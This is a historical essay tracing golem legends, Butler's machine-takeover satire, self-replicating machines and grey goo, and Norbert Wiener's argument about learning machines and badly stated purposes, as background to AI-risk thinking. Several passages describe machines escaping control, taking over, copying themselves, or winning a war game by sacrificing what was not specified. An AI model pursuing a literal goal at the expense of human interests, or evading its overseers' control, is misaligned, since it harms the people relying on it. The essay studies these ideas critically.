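Scholem's retelling of the best-known Prague legend appears in the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*. Loew brings a clay man to life by putting the name of God in its mouth. The golem works for him and protects the Jews of the city from attack. Every Friday he takes the name out, because God's creatures must rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets. While he is praying in the synagogue, the golem swells, flies into a rage and begins to destroy things. When people tell Loew, he runs into the street and tears the name out of its mouth, and it turns back into a lump of clay.

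Loew, too, knows how to stop his golem, and he does so once a week to observe religious law. When he forgets, the golem's rampage shows that the weekly rest was also keeping the neighbours safe. Nobody else in the quarter can stop it, so the whole community briefly loses control because one man is busy elsewhere. Nothing in Loew's orders explains the rampage. The broom is still fetching water when it floods the house, but the golem of Prague has abandoned its work and started acting on its own, which puts this version nearer to revolt than the Chełm legend.

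A version of the tale printed in 1837 connects the golem with the Prague custom of reciting the Sabbath psalm twice, and Scholem's encyclopedia article describes the legend as partly an explanation of such customs. In 1846 the physician Leopold Weisel, writing for a Prague collection called *Sippurim*, made Loew "a skilled mechanic" who has built an automaton and comes to no harm from it. The Jewish Review of Books dates attempts to read the golem as technology run amok to the start of the twentieth century. That date may be right for the idea of the golem running amok, but Weisel had already made it a machine more than fifty years earlier.

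Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, wrote the 1909 book and claimed to have acquired an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. No such manuscript existed, and the supposed eyewitness gets the name of Prague's main river wrong. In Rosenberg's stories, Loew makes the golem to protect the Jews of Prague against the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes. Leiman finds no evidence that the real Loew ever dealt with such a case. Rosenberg was more probably thinking of Leopold Hilsner, a Jew sentenced to death in Bohemia in 1899 after a similar accusation. Rosenberg's golem passes for an ordinary man, works as a synagogue beadle and foils the plots of a wicked priest. It never kills anybody, and Rubin finds no more than a hint of its escaping control. Some years later, Chajim Bloch reworked the book in German without crediting Rosenberg.

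Rubin therefore attributes the rampaging golem largely to the twentieth century, particularly Paul Wegener's 1920 silent film and H. Leivick's 1921 play, though he gives Grimm some credit. The plot is older than that, since Gelbin describes Prague stories from the 1830s onwards in which the golem helps with ordinary chores until one day it gets out of control. But Rubin's date seems about right for when the plot became famous, and comparisons with technology soon followed. Čapek described his robot as "the Golem made flesh by mass production". The physicist Wolfgang Pauli, whose family included the publisher of *Sippurim*, wrote in 1954 that physics had produced the atomic bomb, had become separated from the physicist's soul, and was turning into a sort of golem.

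Even the wilder versions don't make very good propaganda against technology, because somebody always stops the golem. Rubin observes that modern readers have taken comfort from this, concluding that dangerous inventions can still be useful and need not escape our control. His main example is Rabbi Byron Sherwin's *Golems Among Us* (2004), which draws lessons from the legend for cloning, genetic engineering and business. Sherwin supports most of the biotechnology, with conditions, but is much more worried about corporations. He argues that they resemble golems because words create them and can undo them. He thinks the wisdom of the golem-makers lay in "knowing when to stop". That is a fair moral for the story of Elijah of Chełm, who didn't know when to stop, but it gives little help in deciding whether any particular invention has reached that point.

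### Does a golem take its orders too literally?

In writing about AI risk, the golem's fault is that it does exactly what it is told, which hardly features in the legends discussed so far. In "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012), a paper from the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm ask readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful "Golem Genie". It will return in fifty years, and by then readers must have a consistent set of moral principles for it to enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If they tell it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single pleasant experience for ever. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that the other moral theories they consider would also produce a world that almost nobody wants if something so powerful enforced them to the letter. People's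 values are complicated, and people do not know them well enough to write them down, so Muehlhauser and Helm turn to methods for working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The paper explains the name by saying that in some stories the golem of Jewish folklore did exactly as told, often with unintended consequences. It cites Idel's book for the first part, without a page number. Its example of the consequences, a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper, comes from *Feet of Clay*, Terry Pratchett's 1996 comic fantasy novel.

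In an online discussion of AI risk, a reader later asked whether in any real golem tale the golem follows its instructions beyond their intended meaning. He had looked for one and not found it, and he wondered whether people were confusing the golem with the sorcerer's apprentice. Another commenter replied that this was quite possible and that he was probably confused himself. The first reader said he had been too, until he checked. He blamed his own confusion on Pratchett, whose golems tend to carry on with a task forever unless somebody tells them to stop.

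The dated versions mostly support him. Rava's man gets no orders, and neither do the golems of the pietists. Elijah's golem pulls off the rabbi's boots as any servant would, and Grimm says that a golem understands its orders fairly well. Loew's golem goes wrong on the one day when it should have had nothing to do. Yet people repeat the claim as if it were well known. Collet writes, without giving a source, that Loew's orders seemed unambiguous and worked until the golem, having no free will, could not adapt to new situations. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* also finds this fault in unspecified golem narratives and connects it with AI alignment.

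Two modern versions come closer to being stories about losing control. In the early 1890s the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz published a satire in which the golem defends the Jews of Prague against a massacre, so energetically that they beg the rabbi to stop it. They complain that if it goes on, there will be no Gentiles left to heat their ovens on the Sabbath. The golem is doing the job it was made for, but nobody had specified how much defending was enough. However, Peretz was mocking the Jews' attachment to their own weakness, and reading his satire as a theory of badly specified goals would be strained.

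The other is an episode in Rosenberg's collection, which Bloch took over. The rabbi's wife sets the golem to fetch water before Passover. Nobody tells it when to stop, so it keeps pouring after the barrels are full and floods the house, until Loew steps in. This golem does cause damage by doing as it is told, so the forum reader's doubt needs a small correction, but his suspicion about the apprentice was shrewd. Gelbin calls Goethe's ballad an obvious model for later embellishments of the golem story, and this episode resembles the ballad especially closely. If modern readers have confused the golem with the broom, Rosenberg, or someone he borrowed from, had probably already combined them. The plot is also closer to a missing stop command than to literal fulfilment, because the damage comes from work that doesn't end.

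Some writers have proposed that a golem story inspired Goethe, rather than the reverse. Jewish authors first suggested this in the 1840s, when a connection with Goethe carried prestige. It isn't impossible, but Goethe didn't need a golem story as a source, because Lucian's tale from some sixteen centuries earlier already had the water-carrying servant, the flood and the axe.

Two other things may have helped give golems a reputation for being literal. In Yiddish the word came to mean a blockhead, someone likely to misunderstand an errand. Christian writers had also long accused Judaism of clinging to the letter of the law and missing its spirit, and the Jewish Review of Books argues that a clumsy earthen creature, animated by Hebrew letters and able to think only literally, suited that prejudice perfectly. This helps more in explaining why non-Jewish authors liked the figure than in explaining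 any particular story. But it may be part of the reason so many people find the literal-minded golem familiar without having read about one.

None of this weakens Muehlhauser and Helm's argument about the genie, because they take only the name from folklore. They go through simple moral rules one at a time and show what happens when something very powerful enforces each one.

### A computer called Golem

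In the 1950s the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot built Israel's first computer, under the mathematician Chaim Pekeris, and in 1963 it finished a replacement. Scholem, who knew well how little the medieval golem had done, suggested calling the new machine Golem Aleph, "Golem number one". Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why. According to JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*, the machine cost $800,000 and could plot ocean tides and currents. Its builders were already planning a "Super Golem" for problems it couldn't handle, such as forecasting the next day's weather.

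Scholem gave his speech on 17 June 1965. (Lilla's *Ignorance and Bliss* dates it to 1969, but both Collet and the National Library of Israel give the 1965 date.) He began with the legend of Rabbi Loew of Prague and the forgotten Sabbath, which has no basis in Loew's life, as Scholem's own encyclopedia article makes clear. He then compared the two golems. The old one depended on combinations of the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, which the mystics considered the building blocks of the world. The new one needed only two symbols, 0 and 1, and he thought the old Kabbalists would have welcomed the simplification. Each also needed a source of energy, the name of God for the old one and electricity for the new. He found both sadly lacking in speech and in the spontaneous intelligence that speech reveals, which is the comparison that has aged worst.

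He also described where the comparison failed. The golem of Prague had a human form, while he found the computer unattractive and had yet to see any spiritual beauty in it. The golem grew when it became dangerous, but he expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them. He doubted that the golem could correct its mistakes, whereas the computer seemed able, in some ways, to learn and improve itself. He congratulated its builders, whom he called modern Kabbalists, on outdoing the ancient ones.

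The speech was, as Rubin says, somewhat light-hearted. Scholem complained that the Institute had never found the money for his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, preferring applied mathematics and "its sinister possibilities". He closed by asking the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". Gelbin thinks he also had a serious purpose, to reclaim the golem from the Christian writers who had made it a sign of Jewish decadence and turn it into an emblem of Jewish technical skill. As a young man, Scholem had written a poem lamenting what Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem* had done to the figure. His comparison was also much more systematic than the one in Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, published the year before, which hardly mentions the golem outside its title.

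In the same speech he named Wiener and John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, as Loew's spiritual descendants. Some computer scientists have claimed Loew as a literal ancestor. The sociologist Sherry Turkle reported in a footnote to *The Second Self* (1984), her study of people and computers, that several AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had grown up with a family tradition that they were descended from him. She named Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, Gerald Sussman and Joel Moses. Moses told her that other American scientists, including von Neumann and Wiener, had also considered themselves descendants.

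In *Robots and Golems* (1990), a mailing-list exchange with Miller and Boyarin, Morgan Tamplin quoted the footnote and asked whether anybody had ever substantiated these claims, or whether computer science was just appropriating a mythology. The two replies printed with his question were instead about which rabbi had made the golem.

The claims of descent from Loew could be true, since he died in 1609 and left children, and could have an enormous number of living descendants. Other people have claimed him as an ancestor too. The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán was proud of his descent from Loew, whom he regarded as the first genius of applied mathematics. The Prague journalist Egon Erwin Kisch, who also claimed direct descent, wrote in 1938 that a golem would be useful when the Nazis attacked. Wiener's family instead claimed descent from the medieval philosopher Maimonides, though his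 father doubted it. Turkle's footnote is evidence of what some researchers heard at home. A family might well have passed down the name of a famous rabbi for three centuries, but not a memory of his golem, because as far as anyone can tell, nobody connected Loew with a golem until the 1830s.

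## Where does the fear of machines that multiply come from?

None of the golems makes another golem, and the apprentice's broom does not copy itself. The idea of machines that multiply by themselves is newer. It came from factories, where people in the early nineteenth century could watch machines making other machines, and some of them found the sight encouraging. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to “Rise of the Self-Replicators”*, describes the plans of John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who promised in 1833 that machinery could free everybody from work within ten years. Investors would pay only for the first few simple machines, which would then make all the others. Etzler's sums assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year, a rate at which one machine becomes ten billion in ten years. (He got as far as organising a settlement in Venezuela, where at least 23 of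 the emigrants died.)

In his novel *Coningsby* (1844), the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli wrote uneasily of "machines making machines" in Manchester, a sight to inspire "curious, and even awful, speculation" (quoted in Taylor and Dorin, *Babbage Meets Darwin*, 2020). Disraeli didn't say what he feared, but Samuel Butler did after reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) on a sheep farm in New Zealand.

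### Clover and steam engines

On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has appeared after minerals, plants and animals and is developing much faster than they did. Butler compares small watches, which descend from bulky old clocks, to modern animals that descend from much larger ancestors. In his account, machines survive if people find them useful, much as animals survive through natural selection. People also keep making machines better at regulating themselves, and Butler thinks this ability will one day serve machines as intellect has served us.

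In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), Samuel Butler concludes that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expects us to be fairly comfortable, because machines can't eat us and will need us to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He still calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he replies that our servitude must already have begun.

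Butler admitted in the letter that machines would depend entirely on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs, and he joked that courtship between steam engines still seemed a long way off. By the time he published his novel *Erewhon or, Over the Range* in 1872, he had decided that machines already had the means to reproduce. The novel's narrator crosses a mountain range into a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do it.

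The treatise argues that machines have a reproductive system because one machine can systematically produce another. People make them do it, but red clover also needs help to reproduce, from the humble bee (now usually called the bumblebee), and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines'. A thimble never makes a thimble, but a butterfly doesn't directly make a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which turns into a caterpillar. No steam engine has ever built another one, but the treatise describes an engine as a kind of city, with each part made by special machines that breed that part alone.

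The clover comparison is ingenious, but it ignores where the instructions for reproduction are. A bee only moves pollen, and the clover already contains everything that makes the next plant a clover. In 1872 the instructions for making a steam engine were in drawings and in engineers' heads. People therefore contributed much more to the reproduction of machines than bees do to that of clover, including the instructions, which Butler's author most needed the machines themselves to have.

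The comparison works better as an account of motives. A bee visits clover for its own benefit and has no interest in the clover's future. *The Book of the Machines* makes much the same point about manufacturers, who improve machinery because it pays and fall behind their competitors if they stop. Machines can therefore gain the upper hand without wanting anything or staging a revolt. The fear in the chapter is of "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, not of any existing machine. It suggests that their reproductive system might take twenty thousand years, or a hundred thousand, to become much simpler, which is a long time by later standards.

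He asks his country to destroy every improvement of the past three hundred years. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years, after years of wrangling over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars then nearly ruin the country.

### Was Butler serious?

Butler's 1863 letter began circulating again when Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared it on social media. Benj Edwards then wrote about it for Ars Technica, and Slashdot, a technology forum, reposted the article as *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. Edwards called the letter possibly the first published argument for stopping technological progress to keep machines from dominating humanity, and said that Butler later publicly embraced its position.

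Butler later acknowledged the letter as his own, but in *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872* he tells Darwin that the idea that machines will supplant us is "obviously absurd" and that he first developed it "for mere fun". He was writing to apologise because some reviewers had taken the chapters on machines in *Erewhon* as an attack on the theory of evolution. He explains that he included the idea to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition sound plausible. His target was "Butler's analogy", which the editors of Darwin's correspondence identify as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, who had argued from the workings of nature to the government of God. On this account, the treatise parodies arguments from resemblance.

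Butler's public statements support what he told Darwin in his letter of apology, that the argument was without "a particle of serious meaning". In a preface dated June 1872, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and expressed surprise that no reviewer had spotted which book deserved "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy". The letter alone would be weaker evidence, because he had an obvious reason to play down what he had written when apologising to Darwin. He had also published versions of the argument in 1863, 1865 and 1872, which suggests he took it more seriously than he admitted.

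*Erewhon* also contains a reply to the treatise, which people who quote the treatise as a prophecy usually leave out. A second Erewhonian writer argues that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping the rain off, and a train is a large foot that five hundred people can own at once. He also worries about machines, but his concern is that they might make life so easy that the human body degenerates. The reply grew out of another of Butler's newspaper articles. In the 1901 preface, Butler says the view in that article led him to his theory of heredity, which he believed to be quite sound, but he never said anything similar about the idea of machines taking over.

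Taylor and Dorin treat the treatise as representative of Butler's own thinking because it developed from his earlier essays. The same argument would apply to the reply, which contradicts the treatise. Most likely, the takeover began as a joke and remained mostly a joke, though the remarks about competition between manufacturers are shrewd enough to hold up without it. Butler's argument could be sound even if he didn't mean it, but his intentions matter when writers cite him as a Victorian who foresaw a machine takeover, because he told Darwin that the idea was absurd.

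Other Victorians took the idea seriously. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club about an imaginary machine that learns. Bands connect its wheels and tighten each time the same wheels turn together, so that one movement comes to trigger another. Taylor and Dorin quote his suggestion that such a machine might make others like itself, with slight variations, and that natural selection would then favour those best at finding fuel. He was trying to work out how much of the mind could be explained mechanically, and he doesn't seem to have been frightened. Few people outside the club could read the paper until 1994.

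In 1879 one of George Eliot's narrators made a gloomier forecast, in which unconscious machines that repair and reproduce themselves drive humanity to extinction. Butler thought she had copied the idea from his novel *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could easily have come up with it herself, since she knew Darwin and had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication.

### A mate for the creature and a formula for the robots

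More than forty years before Butler's letter, Mary Shelley had already imagined that an artificial being might have children. In *Frankenstein* (1818), the lonely creature asks Victor Frankenstein to make him a female companion and promises that they will go to the wilds of South America and leave people alone. Victor agrees and starts work, but then fears that the pair will have children and that "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", endangering the whole human species. He tears the unfinished female to pieces while the creature watches. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and then his bride.

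Victor is unusual among the makers in these stories because he stops before the dangerous step, and he suffers greatly for it. A stronger species competing for the same planet would be a real threat, but Victor has little evidence that one would arise. The creature asked for company and said nothing about founding a race. Victor never considers making a companion who cannot have children.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) reverses this problem, because its robots cannot reproduce. They are living workers of artificial flesh, made without feelings or the ability to reproduce in order to save money. Taylor and Dorin point out in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* that robots still do most of the work in the robot factory. But they lack the formula for the living material, which the managers keep in a safe. When a scientist gives some robots more human feelings, they come to despise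 their masters and revolt. The last people alive, besieged in the factory, hope to trade the formula for their lives, but the director's wife has burned it. The robots kill everybody except one builder, who cannot rediscover the formula, so the robots seem likely to die out too. In the last scene, however, two robots fall in love, and the builder sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

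Čapek's robots revolt, which Butler's machines never do, but they cannot multiply as Butler's machines can. They have the labour, the factory and the raw materials, but not the formula, which was written on a few sheets of paper. Taylor and Dorin compare this formula to the robots' DNA. Čapek noticed that a population of machines cannot continue itself without the instructions, however many workers it has, a point missing from the clover argument.

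### Turing and *Erewhon*

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass our feeble powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

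Turing names *Erewhon*, which is good evidence that Butler influenced early computing. The evidence that he influenced George Eliot is only a resemblance and his own suspicion. But Turing borrowed the ending and supplied his own reasons for it. In *Erewhon* the machines win because people depend on them and keep breeding better ones, whereas Turing's machines win by thinking, and only a few are needed. Butler's takeover was familiar enough for Turing to use as shorthand, but his mention of it isn't evidence that it had persuaded him of anything.

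### How a machine could copy itself

By then the mathematician John von Neumann had developed a theory of self-replication, whose main idea he set out in a lecture in 1948. Earlier ideas for self-copying machines had raised a simpler form of the difficulty he faced. In 1802 the theologian William Paley imagined a watch that contained moulds and tools for making another watch, and Etzler also relied on moulds. As Taylor observes, it is unclear how a machine could contain a mould of itself. A written plan seems no better, because if the machine needs a complete plan of itself, and the plan is part of the machine, then the plan must contain a plan of itself, and so on without end.

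Von Neumann's way out was to use the same description twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as a text to copy without reading it. His machine has three working parts and a description:

1. The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes, from a supply of ready-made parts.
2. The copier duplicates a description, whatever is in it, and builds nothing.
3. The controller runs the constructor, then the copier. It puts the duplicate description into the newly built machine and sets the new machine free.
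4. The description that goes in at the start describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, and nothing else.

When the controller starts, the constructor builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The new machine still lacks a description, because the original description covers only the other parts. The copier supplies one by copying the original, so there are now two complete machines, each able to repeat the process. Copying the description avoids the endless series of plans, because no plan has to describe the description itself.

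The scheme also allows for evolution. If somebody adds the plan of an extra device to the description, the machine will build an offspring that has the device and a description that includes it, so every later generation will inherit it. An accidental error in the description can be passed on in the same way. In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall argued that no inventor expects a machine to produce others more complex than itself. Taylor and Dorin credit von Neumann with showing, some fifty years later, that a machine can do this. A few years after the lecture, biologists began to find that living cells work on a similar principle, since a cell both reads its DNA to make proteins and copies it for its daughter cells.

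Von Neumann had shown that self-copying machines are logically possible, but not that anybody could build one. His imaginary machine floats in a reservoir stocked with all the parts it needs. Fiction writers made the idea frightening. In Anatoly Dneprov's Russian story "Crabs on the Island" (1958), which Taylor and Dorin summarise, an inventor puts a self-copying metal crab on a desert island with some heaps of metal, hoping that competition among its descendants will produce a better weapon. The crabs get better at competing for metal, and eventually a large one kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

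Norbert Wiener proposed a different kind of copying in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which also contains his argument from tales of magic. He maintained that machines can make other machines "in their own image", though he warned readers not to take his account too seriously as a model of biological reproduction. He treated a machine as something that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In his scheme, the machine to be copied and a second machine with many adjustable settings receive the same random electrical noise. Their outputs are compared, and the second machine is adjusted until it responds as the first does, though it may look quite different and work differently inside.

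Wiener's machine passes on a pattern of action. AI developers do something similar when they train one model to imitate another's answers. Wiener's machines can multiply only if somebody keeps supplying blank ones, so his theory is about imitation more than population growth.

### Thirty-six doublings

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who promoted nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), supplied the numbers that made self-replication frightening. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. If it placed a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

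Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 periods of copying. Each replicator starts copying as soon as it is complete, so the number doubles every period. After 36 doublings there are 2³⁶ of them, or 68,719,476,736. If only the first replicator made copies, there would be just 36 new ones. Etzler's machines, growing tenfold a year, would need more than ten years to reach 2³⁶.

At a billion carbon atoms each, all 68.7 billion replicators would together weigh only about a milligram and a half. Drexler calculated that if the doubling continued, they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, but he added that the bottle would run out of chemicals long before then. Every such calculation has this weakness, because the doubling continues only as long as every copy works and has materials, energy and somewhere to put its waste. Bacteria can divide about as quickly as Drexler's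 replicators, but these limits keep their growth in check.

Each blow of the apprentice's hatchet adds only one broom, so 36 blows would leave him with 37. He would need nearly 69 billion blows to reach Drexler's total. The flood in the poem rises because two brooms keep carrying water at a steady rate, and a single broom could also have drowned him.

Later in the same book Drexler described replicators outside the bottle. Tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in a matter of days. This scenario became known as "grey goo". Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and he used the name to stress that something able to wipe out all life might still have little value and be less interesting than a species of crabgrass. He concluded that some accidents would be too destructive to risk.

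### What became of grey goo

Bill Joy brought the idea to a much larger public with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier inventions because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and enormous installations. He proposed that we give up some of these technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

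Joy's contrast with the bomb is sound. If a machine can copy itself, a single mistake may be enough to cause disaster, and nobody can rely on cleaning up afterwards. But the argument needs replicators that can survive in the open environment, and for these he relied on Drexler. His remedy also requires somebody to decide which knowledge is dangerous. In *Erewhon*, a similar decision about machines leads to years of argument over whether to keep one kind of mangle.

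In the same month, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how fast grey goo could spread. His paper, "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators", starts from energy rather than doubling time, which Drexler had used. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as replicators gives off heat, and the faster the replicators work, the hotter they make their surroundings. Freitas assumed that the process would use about 100 million joules per kilogram. He also assumed that people would notice straight away if the planet warmed by roughly 4°C. Replicators slow enough to cause only that much warming would need about twenty months to consume the living world, and faster ones would be noticed sooner.

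Twenty months would give people more time than a few days, but still not a comfortable amount. Freitas claimed that grey goo could not be both quick and inconspicuous, not that it was impossible. He claimed that people would have time to respond if they were watching and had prepared a defence, so his limits protect people only if they take those precautions.

Drexler returned to the subject in 2004 in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", written with Chris Phoenix. They did not withdraw the arithmetic, but they argued that manufacturing things atom by atom doesn't require a free-living replicator. A desktop factory with its machinery fixed in place could be just as productive, and it could not move around, feed on natural resources or mutate. To build something like grey goo, engineers would have to give a machine many abilities that are difficult to achieve and useless for manufacturing. Phoenix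 and Drexler thought governments should prohibit it anyway, but they were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to make and would attract far more money.

Their answer to grey goo is convincing about accidents but weaker about malice, as they more or less admit. It also assumes the machines are physical objects. Freitas's replicators give off heat as they consume material, and Drexler's have to place a billion atoms for every copy. A program can copy itself without building anything if it can get into another computer with enough room, and researchers now measure whether AI systems can do this unaided. Large models still need expensive hardware, though, and a program that multiplied could run out of suitable computers much as Drexler's replicators run out of chemicals.

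## How did Norbert Wiener turn the old tales into an argument about machines?

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* printed an adapted version the following May. He had been warning about automatic machinery for at least ten years. In a 1949 essay, which Markoff (2013) quotes and says was never published, he foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines while still valuing human beings as they already did. In the lecture he turned from employers to machines that carry out the job people give them, but too fast for those people to follow.

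Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People took comfort from this. They concluded that anyone could interfere with a machine at any time, and many of them dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, while the new ones also did some thinking and communicating. His argument goes roughly like this:

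1. A machine that learns can arrive at strategies its designer did not foresee.
2. It also works much faster than people do. They may be able to understand everything it does, given time, but by then it may have finished the task long ago.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need more than the power to change the machine's course. They also need to find out early enough that the course is wrong.
4. If the machine is too fast for that, and nobody can undo what it does, nobody can correct a badly stated purpose once the machine is running.
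5. The people who start it must therefore make sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener used the old tales only in step 3. For the first two steps, he relied mainly on machines that play checkers.

### Losing at checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, created the best-known of these machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained that such a program scores every legal move on several factors, such as the player's command of the board, the mobility of the pieces and the number of pieces each side would have. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total.

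The choice of weights can change which move the machine plays. Wiener gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as examples of weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose move A earns marks of 3, 1 and 1, and move B earns 2, 3 and 2. With weights of 9:4:4, A scores 35 and B scores 38, so the machine plays B. With 10:3:2, A scores 35 and B scores 33, so it plays A.

A machine that never changes its weights will lose to the same trick every time. A learning machine occasionally stops playing, reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, then uses those weights when it resumes. Its programmer wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights but did not choose the weights it ends up with.

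Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, a machine could play checkers markedly better than the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This goes too far, because losing a game to a program is not the same as losing control of it, and Arthur Samuel could have switched off his checkers program in the middle of a game. But he could no longer predict its moves. This matters to Wiener's argument because a designer who can't predict a machine's moves can't approve them beforehand, and if the machine is fast enough he can't check them as they happen either, so he can only decide in advance what counts as winning.

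In checkers, the rules define what counts as winning. Wiener was more worried about war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to press the nuclear button. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from a war game with invented rules for victory, and if those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival.

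The war game makes a better argument than any of the tales because it explains why the harm would happen even without magic or ill will. If the rules award nothing for survival, a policy that sacrifices survival can score as well as or better than one that preserves it, and the learning procedure keeps whatever scores well.

### The apprentice and the bottle factory

Wiener illustrated step 3 with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but he can't stand up because he gets no signals from his limbs about their position. Wiener argued that this can disable somebody as badly as paralysis. In the same way, the people in charge of a fast machine may be able to turn it off but learn too late that they should.

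He then turned to the sorcerer's apprentice, in a version that leaves out the hatchet, the second broom and the forgotten word. A boy makes the broom carry water and is about to drown when his master comes back. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The young man in Lucian and Goethe doesn't have the stop command, whereas Wiener imagined a case where the command exists but may take too long to find.

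By Wiener's own medical comparison, though, the apprentice's problem is closer to paralysis than to ataxia. He has all the information he needs about the flood and knows very early that the broom should stop, but he can't stop it. The library partly repairs the comparison, because looking things up takes time while the water rises, but his problem is still that he doesn't know how to stop the broom.

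Wiener's next example, which he made up himself, fits best. Somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His problem is like ataxia, because he could presumably have halted the factory with a telephone call on any day of those six months but had no signal that he should.

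The factory also supports step 5, and does so better than the broom. The owner wanted to sell bottles at a profit but programmed the factory to make as many as possible. These goals seem the same until demand falls and the warehouse fills up. This can happen even if the factory makes bottles at an ordinary pace, because sales news arrives more slowly still. Wiener remarked later in the article that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Marx and Engels had used a sorcerer to describe a whole society ruined by overproduction, which is also what ruins Wiener's owner.

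On LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* points out that parts of the article overlap strongly with the forum's own themes. It quotes the passage about the apprentice, then skips to Wiener's sentence about disastrous results, leaving out the bottle factory and "The Monkey's Paw" in between. Wiener used the broom to illustrate delay, but the omission makes it seem to illustrate a badly stated purpose.

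Wiener was partly to blame for this. Right after discussing the factory, he called the apprentice's story one of many based on the assumption that the agencies of magic are literal-minded. He had just used the story to make a different point, and he didn't mention that he was changing the subject.

### Two hundred pounds

Wiener relied on W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" as his example of a wish granted literally. He retold it in 1960 and at greater length in 1964. A sergeant-major back from India shows an old couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death, and the sergeant-major will not talk about his own wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the son has died in an accident there. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200.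 The parents wish their son back. When something knocks at the door that night, they use the last wish to send it away.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener drew from the tales the lesson that magic grants what a person asks for, even if it isn't what he meant or should have asked for. Someone who wants £200, but not in exchange for his son's life, has to say so. Wiener expected the same of automation, and of machines that learn in particular. If a player sets a machine to win a game by its rules, the machine will disregard everything else. He feared that the people who designed war games would ask for victory without specifying what they were unwilling to sacrifice for it.

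The story's own moral is slightly different. In Wiener's summary, the holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate. On that reading, the couple could have worded their wish with great care and still suffered, because their mistake was to wish at all. Wiener's argument also needs the paw to be literal and indifferent, but in Jacobs's story it seems closer to spiteful. A servant who had to produce £200 and cared about nothing else would have no reason to prefer a fatal accident to a forgotten savings account.

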